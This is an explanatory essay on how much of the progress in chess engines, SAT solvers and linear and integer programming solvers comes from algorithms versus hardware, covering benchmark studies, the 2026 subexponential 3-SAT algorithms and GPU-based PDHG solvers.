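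Published estimates of a rating ceiling are scarce. In *Doubling of time control*, a 2016 forum thread, Laskos guessed that Komodo would gain nothing from a doubling of time, and would draw every game against itself, at about 3700 to 3800 on the CCRL scale. Laskos assumed that the engine's evaluation would stay the same while its search became deeper. Laskos later withdrew some of the general claims about draw rates and limiting ratings behind this guess. By April 2025, Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3816 on CCRL's list, and two later versions have each beaten their predecessor. This comparison is loose because ratings depend on the pool of opponents. But the evaluation changed in 2020, contrary to Laskos's assumption, and a ceiling calculated for one kind of evaluation may not hold for another.

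### New engines on old hardware

Some of the progress seen on modern hardware may come from ideas that only work on fast machines. A 2021 post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to find out. The first half would measure how little computation a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on the hardware of its time. The second half would measure how much computation the old engine needs to catch up with the new one running on modern hardware. The ratio of the old engine's computation to the new one's should be similar in both halves if the software simply became better, but far larger in the second if much of the progress was adaptation.

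A forum user called hippke had already done much of the first half by running recent engines with far less computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes tests of Stockfish 8, recompiled to run on old machines. In the post, hippke assumes about 200,000 positions a second for a computer in 2000 and 100 million for one in 2021, and cautions that memory was limited and that running the program without adapting it further probably wasted some of the old machines' power.

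In the test with 110,000 games, Stockfish needed to search fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat Fruit, a leading engine of 2005, or a top human player. At the assumed speed, a computer from 2000 would search that many in half a second. Better software would therefore have been a large advantage on the old hardware too, so adaptation to newer hardware cannot explain most of the progress.

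In the discussion under the prize offer, hippke estimated that algorithms contributed about 70 percent of the gain and hardware 30 percent. The estimate compares 700 Elo from eight years of Stockfish development with 375 Elo from faster computers, at 70 Elo per doubling of computing power. But hippke also wrote that computing power grew 400-fold, which is nearly nine doublings and would give about 600 Elo. A gain of 375 Elo corresponds to 40-fold growth. With 400-fold growth, the split would be close to even, as Grace found. Another commenter objected that matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate the gains from software.

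The matches between Stockfish 14 and 17 are a smaller version of the experiment. Stockfish 17's advantage was equivalent to 16 times as much computing time with one minute per player, but only six times as much with ten seconds. At least some of the recent progress therefore depends on having enough computation to use it. Neural networks may strengthen this effect, since in hippke's tests Leela gained slightly more than traditional engines from extra computing power and lost more strength when it had little.

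## SAT solvers and the theory of satisfiability

Programmers have entered satisfiability solvers in competitions since 1992. Theorists also had a widely believed conjecture about how fast any solver could be, whereas chess has no theory of how little computation good play requires. The conjecture was disproved in October 2026, so the field shows how much one can learn about practical progress from such a limit.

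Here is a small satisfiability (SAT) problem, with four variables that can each be true or false:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not c or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

Each bracket is a clause, and at least one of its entries must be true. Every clause here has three entries, so this is a 3-SAT problem. If a is true and c is false, the formula is true whatever b and d are. If a and c are both true, the second clause requires d to be true and the third requires it to be false, so no solution has both a and c true. A program could try all 16 combinations of values for the four variables, but each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and 100 variables have about 10³⁰.

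### How a modern solver searches

Nearly all leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which developed in the late 1990s from DPLL, a 1962 algorithm. On the formula above, a CDCL solver might begin by deciding, or guessing, that a is true. It then propagates, which means it looks for clauses where only one entry can still be true, because that entry must be true. It finds none, so it guesses that b is true and then that c is true. The last two clauses now require opposite values of d, which is a conflict.

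DPLL would undo its latest guess and make c false. If it later changed b, it could guess c again while a was still true, and reach the same contradiction. A CDCL solver traces the conflict to a and c, but not b. It adds a new clause, (not a or not c), and jumps back past the guess about b to the point where only a had a value. The new clause then forces c to be false, and the formula is satisfied. A learned clause with two entries rules out a quarter of all combinations, however many variables the formula has.

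From time to time the solver drops its guesses and restarts, keeping the learned clauses and usually beginning with variables that took part in recent conflicts. If it reaches a conflict that depends on no guesses, the formula has no solution.

Clause learning reduces the number of steps, but some of the gains came from doing less bookkeeping at each step. Chaff, a solver from 2001, monitors only two entries in each clause, because a clause cannot force a variable's value while two of its entries could still be true.

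Donald Knuth wrote a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver in the same plain style, which makes them easy to compare. On a 2019 computer, the DPLL solver solved 4 of a set of 200 problems and the CDCL solver solved 98. On a 1999 computer, they solved 6 and 31 respectively. Twenty years of better hardware therefore did not help the plain DPLL solver solve more of these problems, although it solved 45 on the 2019 computer when another program simplified the formulas first.

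### The time leap challenge

Those figures come from *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020), whose experiment resembles the one proposed for chess. It compared old solvers (Grasp, zChaff and siege) on new hardware with new solvers (Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19) on old hardware. The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of the 200 problems. The table also includes MiniSat, a popular solver from between the two periods.

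| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 84 | 178 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers averaged 94 problems on the old machine, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting any problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, which is at the upper end of Grace's range for six domains.

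The two kinds of progress also depended on each other. Moving from the old machine to the new one let the old solvers solve an average of 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, did worse than MiniSat on the 1999 machine. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but they suspected that MapleSat19's data structures and tuning suited modern hardware.

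The results for the old solvers are unreliable. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, called the experiment "bogus", partly because it used a small, uncommon set of problems and nobody had checked the answers. On one problem with no solution, zChaff reported within a tenth of a second that it had found one, and Grasp made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues argue that correcting such errors would make the new solvers look much better.

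### Whether solvers have stopped improving

Biere and colleagues repaired the code of 24 historic solvers, mostly competition winners from 1992 to 2022, and ran them on the same type of 2016 machine. They used 2,000 problems from six competitions and allowed 5,000 seconds per problem. They wanted to test a claim by Karem Sakallah, Joao Marques-Silva and others that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades.

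Newer solvers generally solved more problems in all six sets. Improvement was slow in most years, with jumps every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. A later one came in 2016 or 2019, depending on the problem set. Biere and colleagues attribute it to a combination of techniques, including local search, which starts by giving every variable a value and then repairs the assignment by changing one variable at a time.

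Progress has become hard to see on the oldest problems. On the 100 problems from 2002, the 2019 winner came first, ahead of the winners from 2020 to 2022, and the 2013 winner beat those of 2015, 2016 and 2018. But on the 300 problems from 2011, the three newest solvers took the top three places, with the newest first. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all enter or organise the competitions, and that developers tune new solvers on earlier competition problems. However, the 2022 winner also did well on the 2022 problems, which its developers had not seen.

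In the time leap data, the size of the apparent slowdown depends on the scale used. On the 2019 machine, siege (2003) left 107 problems unsolved, MiniSat (2008) left 22, and MapleSat19 (2019) left 5. The number solved therefore rose by 85 in the first five years but by only 17 in the next eleven, an elevenfold drop in the yearly gain. The number unsolved shrank almost fivefold in the first period and more than fourfold in the second, so its yearly rate of proportional decline fell by a factor of only a little over two. Progress did slow after the 2000s, but much of the elevenfold drop arose because few problems were left to solve.

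Gains in competitions carry over to some applications but not all. Many applications call a solver thousands of times on slightly different formulas, which is called incremental SAT. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, in *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT*, compared competition winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat on such tasks. According to Biere and colleagues, the comparison showed no improvement on one major group of optimisation problems, except in two families. On another incremental task, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, the newer solver CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin.

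### Competition results to 2026

The number of problems that each year's winner solves cannot show a trend, because both the problems and the hardware change. The SAT Competition rules require each team to submit 20 new problems, at least ten of which must take MiniSat more than a minute but be ones the team's own solver can solve within an hour. The problems therefore get harder as solvers improve. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best solver on a single processor core solved 327 of 400 problems. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 276, on a different machine and a different set of problems. The lower number does not mean that solvers got worse.

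Comparisons within one year are more useful. In 2025 the leading solver averaged 716 seconds on problems with a solution, and the runner-up averaged 1,397, with each unsolved problem counted as 10,000 seconds. On problems without a solution, the top three were within 1.4 percent of each other. The small gap may mean that solvers had reached a limit on these problems, or it may reflect how similar the solvers were, since several were variants of one program, Kissat.

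The 2026 results suggest that solvers could still gain from a new technique. Many formulas contain interchangeable parts. For example, if a formula encodes whether 11 guests can each have their own room when there are only 10 rooms, an arrangement that fails will still fail after two guests swap. Satsuma adds clauses that rule out many such equivalent arrangements before the search begins. A combination of Satsuma and Kissat won the 2026 sequential track, while a similar entry had finished outside the top three in 2025. The parallel solver Mallob won by three problems in 2025 and by 18 in 2026, when Satsuma was added. AI can also improve solver code. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes a system that beat the 2025 champion on the 2024 problems, although it had used those problems for feedback.

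In the 2026 results, a large increase in computing power also added few problems to the count. The sequential winner solved 276 problems with at most 5,000 seconds on one core. Mallob solved 300 with 1,000 seconds on 32 cores, and 301 with 200 seconds on 800 cores. The 800-core limit allows 32 times as much processor time as the sequential limit, but Mallob solved only 25 more problems. Parallel solvers waste some of their time, so the comparison is inexact. But it implies that a new algorithm could save a lot of computation and still solve only a few more problems.

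### Bounds for 3-SAT before 2026

Theorists count the steps an algorithm needs on the hardest formulas with n variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. A simple improvement is to pick a clause such as (a or b or c) and consider three cases: a is true; a is false and b is true; or both are false and c is true. These cases settle one, two and three variables respectively, and repeating the procedure takes about 1.84ⁿ steps.

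In 1985 Monien and Speckenmeyer published a method that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak 2021) lists two later results, one by Makino and colleagues and one by Hertli, whose method makes random choices. The table also gives each running time as 2^(cn), where a smaller c means a faster algorithm.

| Method | Steps | c | Steps for 100 variables |
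|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 2ⁿ | 1 | 10³⁰ |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.618ⁿ | 0.69 | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Makino and colleagues | 1.3303ⁿ | 0.41 | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Hertli (randomised) | 1.308ⁿ | 0.39 | 5 × 10¹¹ |

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, c cannot fall to zero. Even if the hypothesis is true, the remaining room for improvement is unknown, because the lowest possible c could be 0.38 or 0.001.

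A stronger version held that c must approach 1 as the permitted clause length grows, so for formulas with long clauses no algorithm would do much better than trying every combination. Researchers used both hypotheses to argue that algorithms for many other problems were close to optimal.

### The refutation

The refutations by OpenAI and Anthropic are algorithms that solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) steps. Up to a constant factor, which the O allows for, log log n / √(log n) takes the place of c. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no positive c can be a limit. The algorithms also work for any fixed clause length, which refutes the stronger hypothesis, and they count all the solutions instead of finding just one. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input, in 14 million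 tokens (word fragments) of output.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's version works. Roughly, the algorithm divides the formula into many pieces, each with a table of numbers describing which values are possible there. Every two pieces share a string of bits on which they must agree. To count the solutions, the algorithm has to multiply the matching table entries and add up the products over every possible combination of strings, which would take far too long to do directly.

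The pieces must agree, and the new step is to rewrite this requirement as a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. Counting the numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3 involves the same kind of cancellation. There are 50 divisible by 2 and 33 by 3, and subtracting the 16 divisible by both leaves 67. In the SAT algorithm, each term takes little computation if the pieces are combined in the right order, which differs from term to term. Combining pieces produces a smaller problem of the same form, so the algorithm can repeat the procedure.

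Each extra level of repetition squares the number of pieces and multiplies the overhead, measured as an exponent per shared bit, by about 0.71. If the first level has 16 pieces, the second has 256 and the third has 65,536, by which point the exponent has halved. Halving it again takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ pieces. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the exponent halves whenever the logarithm of the number of pieces quadruples, which gives the square root of log n.

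Results that relied on the old hypotheses have lost their support, but they may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to a conjecture Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. In terms of 3-SAT, it holds that no algorithm can run in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because dividing n by √(log n) reduces it less than raising it to any such power would. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old lower bounds still hold under this conjecture in slightly weaker form. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithms don't give a faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

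### Why practical solving has not changed

The new running time is better only for enormous formulas. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the new algorithm takes about 2^967,000 steps for a million variables, whereas Makino and colleagues' method takes about 2^412,000. Under the same assumptions, the new algorithm becomes faster than theirs at about 2^462 variables and faster than Hertli's at about 2^553. Both counts far exceed the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

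The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, beats the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only above about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, and refines the construction to lower this threshold to 2^(8.6 billion). The main version of OpenAI's algorithm only performs exhaustive search below about 2^(10.9 billion) variables. Majdoddin also shows, under a simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the earlier methods below about 2^6000 variables. This is a method barrier, so a different technique might do better, but any algorithm in this class will remain a galactic algorithm.

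Some researchers have discussed whether a version of the algorithm could help solve SAT problems in practice. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow answers in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that "it will never beat CDCL". Majdoddin's figures support this for the known algorithms, but they cannot rule out a practical method based on a future idea.

As a conjectured limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was therefore a poor guide to practical progress, both before and after its refutation. While it was still widely believed, solvers improved from solving 71 of 200 problems in 2001 to 195 in 2019, with all of them run on the same 2019 machine. Its refutation made none of them faster. The hypothesis concerned how running time grows on the hardest formulas, whereas CDCL solvers improved on the formulas people wanted to solve, many of which have regularities that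 a solver can exploit.

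## Linear and integer programming solvers, on CPUs and GPUs

Between 1988 and 2004, a leading solver for linear programming, a planning method widely used by oil companies and airlines, became about 3,300 times faster on fixed hardware. In the mid-1980s, specialists had generally thought such software was mature. Its main algorithm was almost 40 years old, and few expected the software to get much faster. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, calls this belief "totally wrong". After 2004, progress almost stopped until researchers in the 2020s found a method that runs well on graphics processors (GPUs).

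### Linear programs and integer programs

A linear program is the problem of finding the highest or lowest possible value of a sum, such as total profit, subject to limits on other sums. Suppose a workshop earns $500 on each table and $400 on each cabinet. Each table takes six hours of carpentry and one of painting, and each cabinet takes four hours of carpentry and two of painting. The workshop has 24 hours of carpentry and six hours of painting available each week. If it makes x tables and y cabinets a week, the problem is to maximise 500x + 400y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, and neither x nor y being negative.

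The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, which earns $2,100. This works if the workshop can finish a cabinet the following week. If it has to make whole items, the problem becomes an integer program. A problem in which only some of the quantities must be whole is a mixed-integer program (MIP). Rounding down to 3 tables and 1 cabinet earns $1,900, but 4 tables and no cabinets earn $2,000, so rounding can miss the best answer. Mathematicians have known since 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has found a method that guarantees this for integer programs.

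### Simplex and interior-point methods

The workshop's possible plans form a four-sided region whose corners are no production, four tables, three cabinets, and the mix of 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets. One corner is always at least as good as every other plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at a corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. Here it could go from no production to four tables, which earn $2,000, and then to the mix, which earns $2,100. The next corner, three cabinets, earns only $1,200, so the method stops at the mix. Real problems can take millions of these moves, called pivots.

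Interior-point methods go through the middle of the region instead of around its edge. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published one that was useful in practice. At each step the solver finds a direction of improvement by solving a large system of equations. Each step takes much more computation than a pivot, but large problems need far fewer steps. A procedure called crossover then usually converts the answer into a corner solution. Corner solutions are very accurate, and the simplex method can quickly solve a slightly changed problem by starting from one.

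Karmarkar's work also revived interest in the older simplex method. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, recalls that simplex programs "unexpectedly kept pace" in the 1990s. One reason was dual simplex, a variant that Lemke had proposed in 1954 but that solvers had used almost only to re-solve slightly changed problems.

### Branch and cut

A MIP solver begins by ignoring the whole-number requirement. For the workshop this gives $2,100, so no whole-number plan can earn more. The plan has 1.5 cabinets, so the solver splits the problem into one part with at least two cabinets and another with at most one, a step called branching. Plans in the first part earn at most $1,800. The best plan in the second has 3⅓ tables and one cabinet and earns about $2,067, so the solver splits that part again. The workshop can earn $1,900 with at most three tables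 and $2,000 with at least four. No other part can beat $2,000, so making four tables is the best plan.

Cutting can avoid some of the branching. Halving the carpentry limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12. Adding the painting limit gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y is a whole number, it cannot exceed 4. This new limit, called a cutting plane, excludes the plan with 1.5 cabinets without excluding any whole-number plan. Solving the linear program again with this limit added gives four tables, without any branching.

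Modern solvers combine the two methods in an approach called branch and cut. They also simplify the problem beforehand (presolving) and use quick heuristics to find good solutions early. Once the solver has a good solution, it can discard every subproblem that cannot lead to a better one. *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (Rothberg, 2026) reports that version 13 of the commercial solver Gurobi has 26 types of cutting plane and 52 heuristics. Together, these techniques can greatly reduce the search. In one of Bixby's examples, a supply-chain schedule, the 1997 version of the solver CPLEX examined 489,870 subproblems. The 2007 version added 215 cutting planes and examined 12 subproblems.

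### The record for linear programs

The best-known example of progress is a production-planning problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, often associated with the mathematician Martin Grötschel. Bixby used a 2 GHz Pentium 4 to run three versions of CPLEX on it. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a speed-up of about 43,500-fold from first to last. The fastest run still used Dantzig's simplex method.

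Linear programming algorithms improved far more than those for most other problems. Bixby reported a 3,300-fold algorithmic speedup across a set of problems between 1988 and 2004, or about 66 percent a year, counting the fastest of three algorithms on each problem. Computers became about 1,600 times faster over the same period. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004, and in 2015 that they had seen little.

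*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) confirms the slowdown. They compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 on the same computer, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. Of 60 linear programs, both groups solved 56 within a day, and the new solvers were about nine times faster, a gain of roughly 12 percent a year. Often no single algorithm had become faster, but users could choose a faster one than any available around 2001.

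Computers with more memory also made it possible to solve much larger problems. Koch and colleagues describe a linear program with 29 million variables that nobody could solve when it became public in 2008. In 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days. About a decade later, newer software on a machine with 88 cores solved it in 16.5 hours.

### The record for integer programs

Bixby tested twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 MIPs from companies and universities. He compared each version with the next and multiplied the average speed-ups, which gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times.

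By far the largest jump came in 1998, when version 6.5 was more than ten times as fast as version 6.0. Grötschel and Nešetřil (2023), in *The Mathematics of László Lovász*, put the gain at almost tenfold and attribute it to cutting planes and supporting features. In 1958, Ralph Gomory had published a way to generate cutting planes automatically, and researchers in the 1980s had used cutting planes to solve real problems that defeated ordinary branching. But commercial programs kept the basic MIP methods of the 1970s until the late 1990s, when CPLEX's developers systematically went through the unused research. Integer programming had therefore stagnated well short of any limit, while commercial developers left known improvements unused.

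Several of the developers, including Bixby, later produced Gurobi, whose first version roughly matched the 2007 version of CPLEX. The next six steps, up to version 6.5 in 2015, brought speed-ups of 2.4, 2.2, 1.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.4. Multiplying these by the CPLEX gains gives a total speed-up of about 1.1 million since 1991. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a total of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015. That figure seems to come from the same calculation with slightly older Gurobi figures, since 780,000 is about 27 times 29,000 and Bixby measured a 27.6-fold gain up to Gurobi 6.0.

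Later versions of Bixby's chart give a total of 3.5 million for 2019 and, according to Grötschel (2024), 6.4 million for 2023. The table shows the gain between these totals.

| Period | Speed-up from software | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2007 | 29,530 | 90% |
| 2007–2015 | 38.6 | 58% |
| 2015–2019 | about 3.1 | 32% |
| 2019–2023 | about 1.8 | 16% |

Solvers doubled in speed about every 13 months in the first period and about every four and a half years in the last. The rates are approximate because the chart joins tests from different years, but the decline is too large for rounding to explain. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that Bixby, as head of Gurobi, had an incentive to show a lot of progress. That incentive makes the slowdown in the company's own figures more convincing.

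Koch and colleagues found smaller gains for MIPs than Bixby did. Of their 339 MIPs, 105 could be solved within a day by both the solvers of 2020 and those of around 2001. On these, the newer solvers were about 50 times faster, a gain of 22 percent a year. Computers became about 20 times faster, for a combined gain of about 1,000-fold. Some of the 50-fold gain depended on newer hardware, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores while the old ones mostly used one.

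The speed-up excludes problems that only the new solvers could finish. In MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of test problems, the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 even with a day per problem on the modern computer. The new solvers typically needed less than two minutes for these. More time would have helped the old solvers little, since only 14 problems took them between two hours and a day.

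Koch and colleagues expected diminishing returns because each new idea seemed to help a smaller share of problems, but they still saw significant improvements with every release. Many problems also remained unsolved. In 2015 Gurobi could find a provably best solution for 75 percent of 3,550 models within 30,000 seconds, and in 2020 five problems from a 2003 collection had still not been solved.

### How the choice of test changes the speed-up

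When an old solver fails on a problem that a new one solves, the measured speedup depends on the time limit, because testers usually count a failure as if the solver had finished exactly at the limit. If the new solver takes 100 seconds, it appears 36 times faster with a one-hour limit and 864 times faster with a 24-hour limit. Some testers count a failure as ten times the limit, which would raise the latter figure to 8,640.

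Koch and colleagues show how large this effect is on the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017. The average speed-up was 37 with a one-hour limit and no penalty, 335 with a 24-hour limit and no penalty, and 8,125 with a 24-hour limit and a hundredfold penalty. They therefore reported the 50-fold gain only for problems that both groups solved, and counted the others separately.

Multiplying the gains between successive versions can also produce a very large total that may not describe the speed-up on any typical model. Bixby's test compared each pair of versions only on models that at least one of them could solve, so early gains could come from easy models and later gains from harder ones. Koch and colleagues cite Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last of the same CPLEX versions, which found an average speed-up of 67.9, compared with Bixby's 29,000. Lodi's figure probably understates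 the progress, because the 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the models within 30,000 seconds and might have needed years for some of the rest.

The measured speed-up also depends on which problems are tested. In a study of progress between 1997 and 2002, the average speed-up was about 12, but it was 528 for models that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. According to slides by Koch and colleagues, the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark was limited to problems that at least one solver of the time could solve within four hours and that took at least half of the solvers ten seconds or more. These rules favour newer solvers because they admit problems that had only recently become solvable and exclude those that were still too hard. Developers also tune their solvers on such collections.

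Hardware estimates vary just as widely. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) puts the hardware speed-up from 1993 to 2013 at about 320,000, whereas Hernandez and Brown use about 1,500 for 21 years. Koch and colleagues measured the speed-up directly by running unchanged simplex code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern processor, where it ran 20 times faster. So whether algorithms or hardware contributed more to progress in MIPs depends heavily on how one measures each.

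### Why the older methods suit GPUs poorly

A GPU can do thousands of similar calculations at once. The simplex method can make little use of this, because each pivot depends on the result of the previous one. The calculation within a pivot is also hard to divide, since almost all the numbers in its equations are zero. Bixby reported in 2012 that attempts to run simplex in parallel had essentially failed, even on ordinary processors (CPUs).

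Interior-point methods are better suited to parallel computing. Their main task is factorisation, which rewrites a matrix (a table of numbers) so that a system of equations is easy to solve. Rothberg (2026), in *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms*, notes that CPUs with many cores do this well. But eliminating one variable often adds nonzero numbers to other equations, so the solver must first look for an order of elimination that adds few, and this search is hard to run in parallel. Some eliminations also have to wait for others, and the nonzero numbers are scattered through memory, whereas GPUs work best on large, regular blocks. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used a GPU.

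### The primal-dual hybrid gradient method

The method that changed this avoids factorisation altogether. Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock described the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) in 2011 with applications to imaging, and in 2021 David Applegate and colleagues adapted it to large linear programs in a solver called PDLP. It keeps a plan, x, which gives a quantity for each variable, and a list of prices, y, with one for each constraint. Suppose the aim is to minimise the total cost of a plan that meets certain requirements exactly. Each round has four steps:

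1. For each variable, compare its cost with the value, at current prices, of what it contributes to the requirements. Reduce the variable if it costs more than it contributes, and increase it if it costs less. Replace any negative quantity with zero.
2. Project the plan forward by repeating the change just made.
3. Raise the price of any requirement that the projected plan fails to meet, and lower the price of any that it exceeds.
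4. Stop if the remaining errors are small enough, and otherwise begin another round.

In symbols, with costs c, requirements b and a matrix A of coefficients, the first three steps are

x_new = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))

y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x))

where τ and σ set the sizes of the steps. The costly operations are multiplying by A and by Aᵀ, which is A with its rows and columns swapped. Each multiplication consists of many separate sums, which a GPU can compute at the same time.

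For example, suppose a buyer needs exactly one tonne of grain, which costs $1. The answer is x = 1, with a price of y = 1. If both start at zero and both step sizes are one half, the price reaches $1.50 after three rounds while the plan is still to buy nothing. By round six the plan is to buy one tonne, but the price is $1.56, so the quantity keeps rising, to 1.42 tonnes in round eight. It then falls to 0.82 in round 14 before rising again. The plan and price gradually spiral in to the answer.

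A solver with restarts uses this circling by starting again from an average of its rounds once it has made enough progress. For example, rounds 6 to 17 make up one full circle, and their average is 1.08 tonnes at $1.00. This is closer to the answer than round 17 itself, at 0.93 tonnes and $1.13.

Preconditioning, or scaling, multiplies the rows and columns of A by factors that bring its entries closer in size. Without it, a step that suits a constraint in grams may be far too large or too small for one in tonnes. Rothberg calls scaling "absolutely crucial" for PDHG.

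### GPU solvers up to 2026

Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang wrote a GPU version of PDLP called cuPDLP, and in 2025 they and Zedong Peng released a faster successor, cuPDLPx. HPR-LP, from another group, uses a related method. Commercial developers have also adopted the approach, including Gurobi, which offers PDHG, and NVIDIA, which has a solver called cuOpt.

The largest gains are on huge problems. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) tests the ShardLP solver on Google's benchmark for PDLP and compares its run times with published CPU times. The GPU times below include loading and preparation, and a dash marks a run that did not reach its target.

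| Problem | Variables (millions) | GPUs | ShardLP on GPUs | PDLP on CPU | Gurobi on CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP-Gaia-100M | 1,185 | 8 | 16 minutes | 21.1 hours | – |
| Mediterranean | 208 | 2 | 98 minutes | 32.6 hours | – |
| Supply Chain | 201 | 1 | 4 minutes | 18.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| TSP-Gaia-10M | 61 | 1 | 6 minutes | 3.0 hours | 28.1 hours |
| Design Match | 40 | 2 | 6 minutes | 9.3 hours | 32.4 hours |
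| Production Inventory | 18 | 1 | 39 minutes | – | 5.8 hours |

On the four problems that Gurobi solved, ShardLP was between 9 and about 310 times faster. It reached the target on nine of the benchmark's eleven problems, one more than PDLP on a CPU.

On ordinary problems, the best CPU solvers still outperform GPU solvers. *D-PDLP* (2026) compares solvers on a standard set of problems maintained by Hans Mittelmann, all at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. COPT, a commercial solver that uses simplex and interior-point methods, solved 50 problems. On one GPU, cuPDLPx solved 46 and took 2.13 times as long on average. GPUs can do even worse when there are many separate problems to solve. In *manylp* (2026), which uses 185,088 linear programs from simulations of cell metabolism, cuOpt's standard PDHG mode solved about one problem every four seconds, while a mode that combined the GPU with the CPU solved 17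 per second.

### Speed at equal accuracy

Solvers with the same nominal tolerance can differ greatly in accuracy. In the simplex method, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ normally means that no constraint may be violated by more than 10⁻⁶. PDHG solvers usually measure the combined violation relative to the norm of the constraints' right-hand sides. If that norm is 10 million, the same tolerance allows a combined violation of about 10.

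Rothberg reports that, with Gurobi's default settings on 43 of Mittelmann's problems, the typical largest error was about 10⁻¹⁰ for simplex, 10⁻⁸ for interior-point methods without crossover and 10⁻⁴ for PDHG. A rough answer may be good enough when the input is a forecast, but an airline cannot use a schedule that assigns the same aircraft to two flights at once.

Users who need an accurate answer can tighten PDHG's tolerance, which usually makes the run considerably longer, or run crossover afterward. But crossover resembles the simplex method and is about as hard to run in parallel. If the starting solution is poor, crossover may also leave a lot of work for simplex to finish. The advantage of GPUs therefore shrinks as the required accuracy rises. The times in the table above do not show how fast ShardLP would reach simplex's accuracy.

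GPU solvers also lack some standard features and still need a CPU. *H-PDLP* (2026) notes that cuPDLPx and HPR-LP cannot detect problems that have no solution. In *Presolving for GPU-Accelerated First-Order LP Solvers* (2026), a laptop simplified each problem before a GPU solved it.

Low accuracy matters less if the solution only guides a search. In a second study, Rothberg replaced the usual linear programming method inside Gurobi's MIP solver with PDHG on a GPU. The developers had to switch off several features, including Gomory's cutting planes, which need a corner solution. Roughly 20 of the 87 test problems improved, but there was no gain overall. For one airline's very difficult models, the new approach found near-optimal schedules ten times faster than Gurobi's default methods. Bixby had estimated in 2012 that slow linear programs prevented about 2 percent of real MIPs from being solved,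 and these are the ones most likely to benefit.

### Hardware progress or algorithmic progress

Some of the speed-up comes from hardware. Rothberg's GPU performs PDHG iterations on large problems about 40 times faster than an eight-core CPU. In the benchmark above, ShardLP was between 20 and 300 times faster than PDLP on a CPU, though ShardLP may also include improvements to the algorithm.

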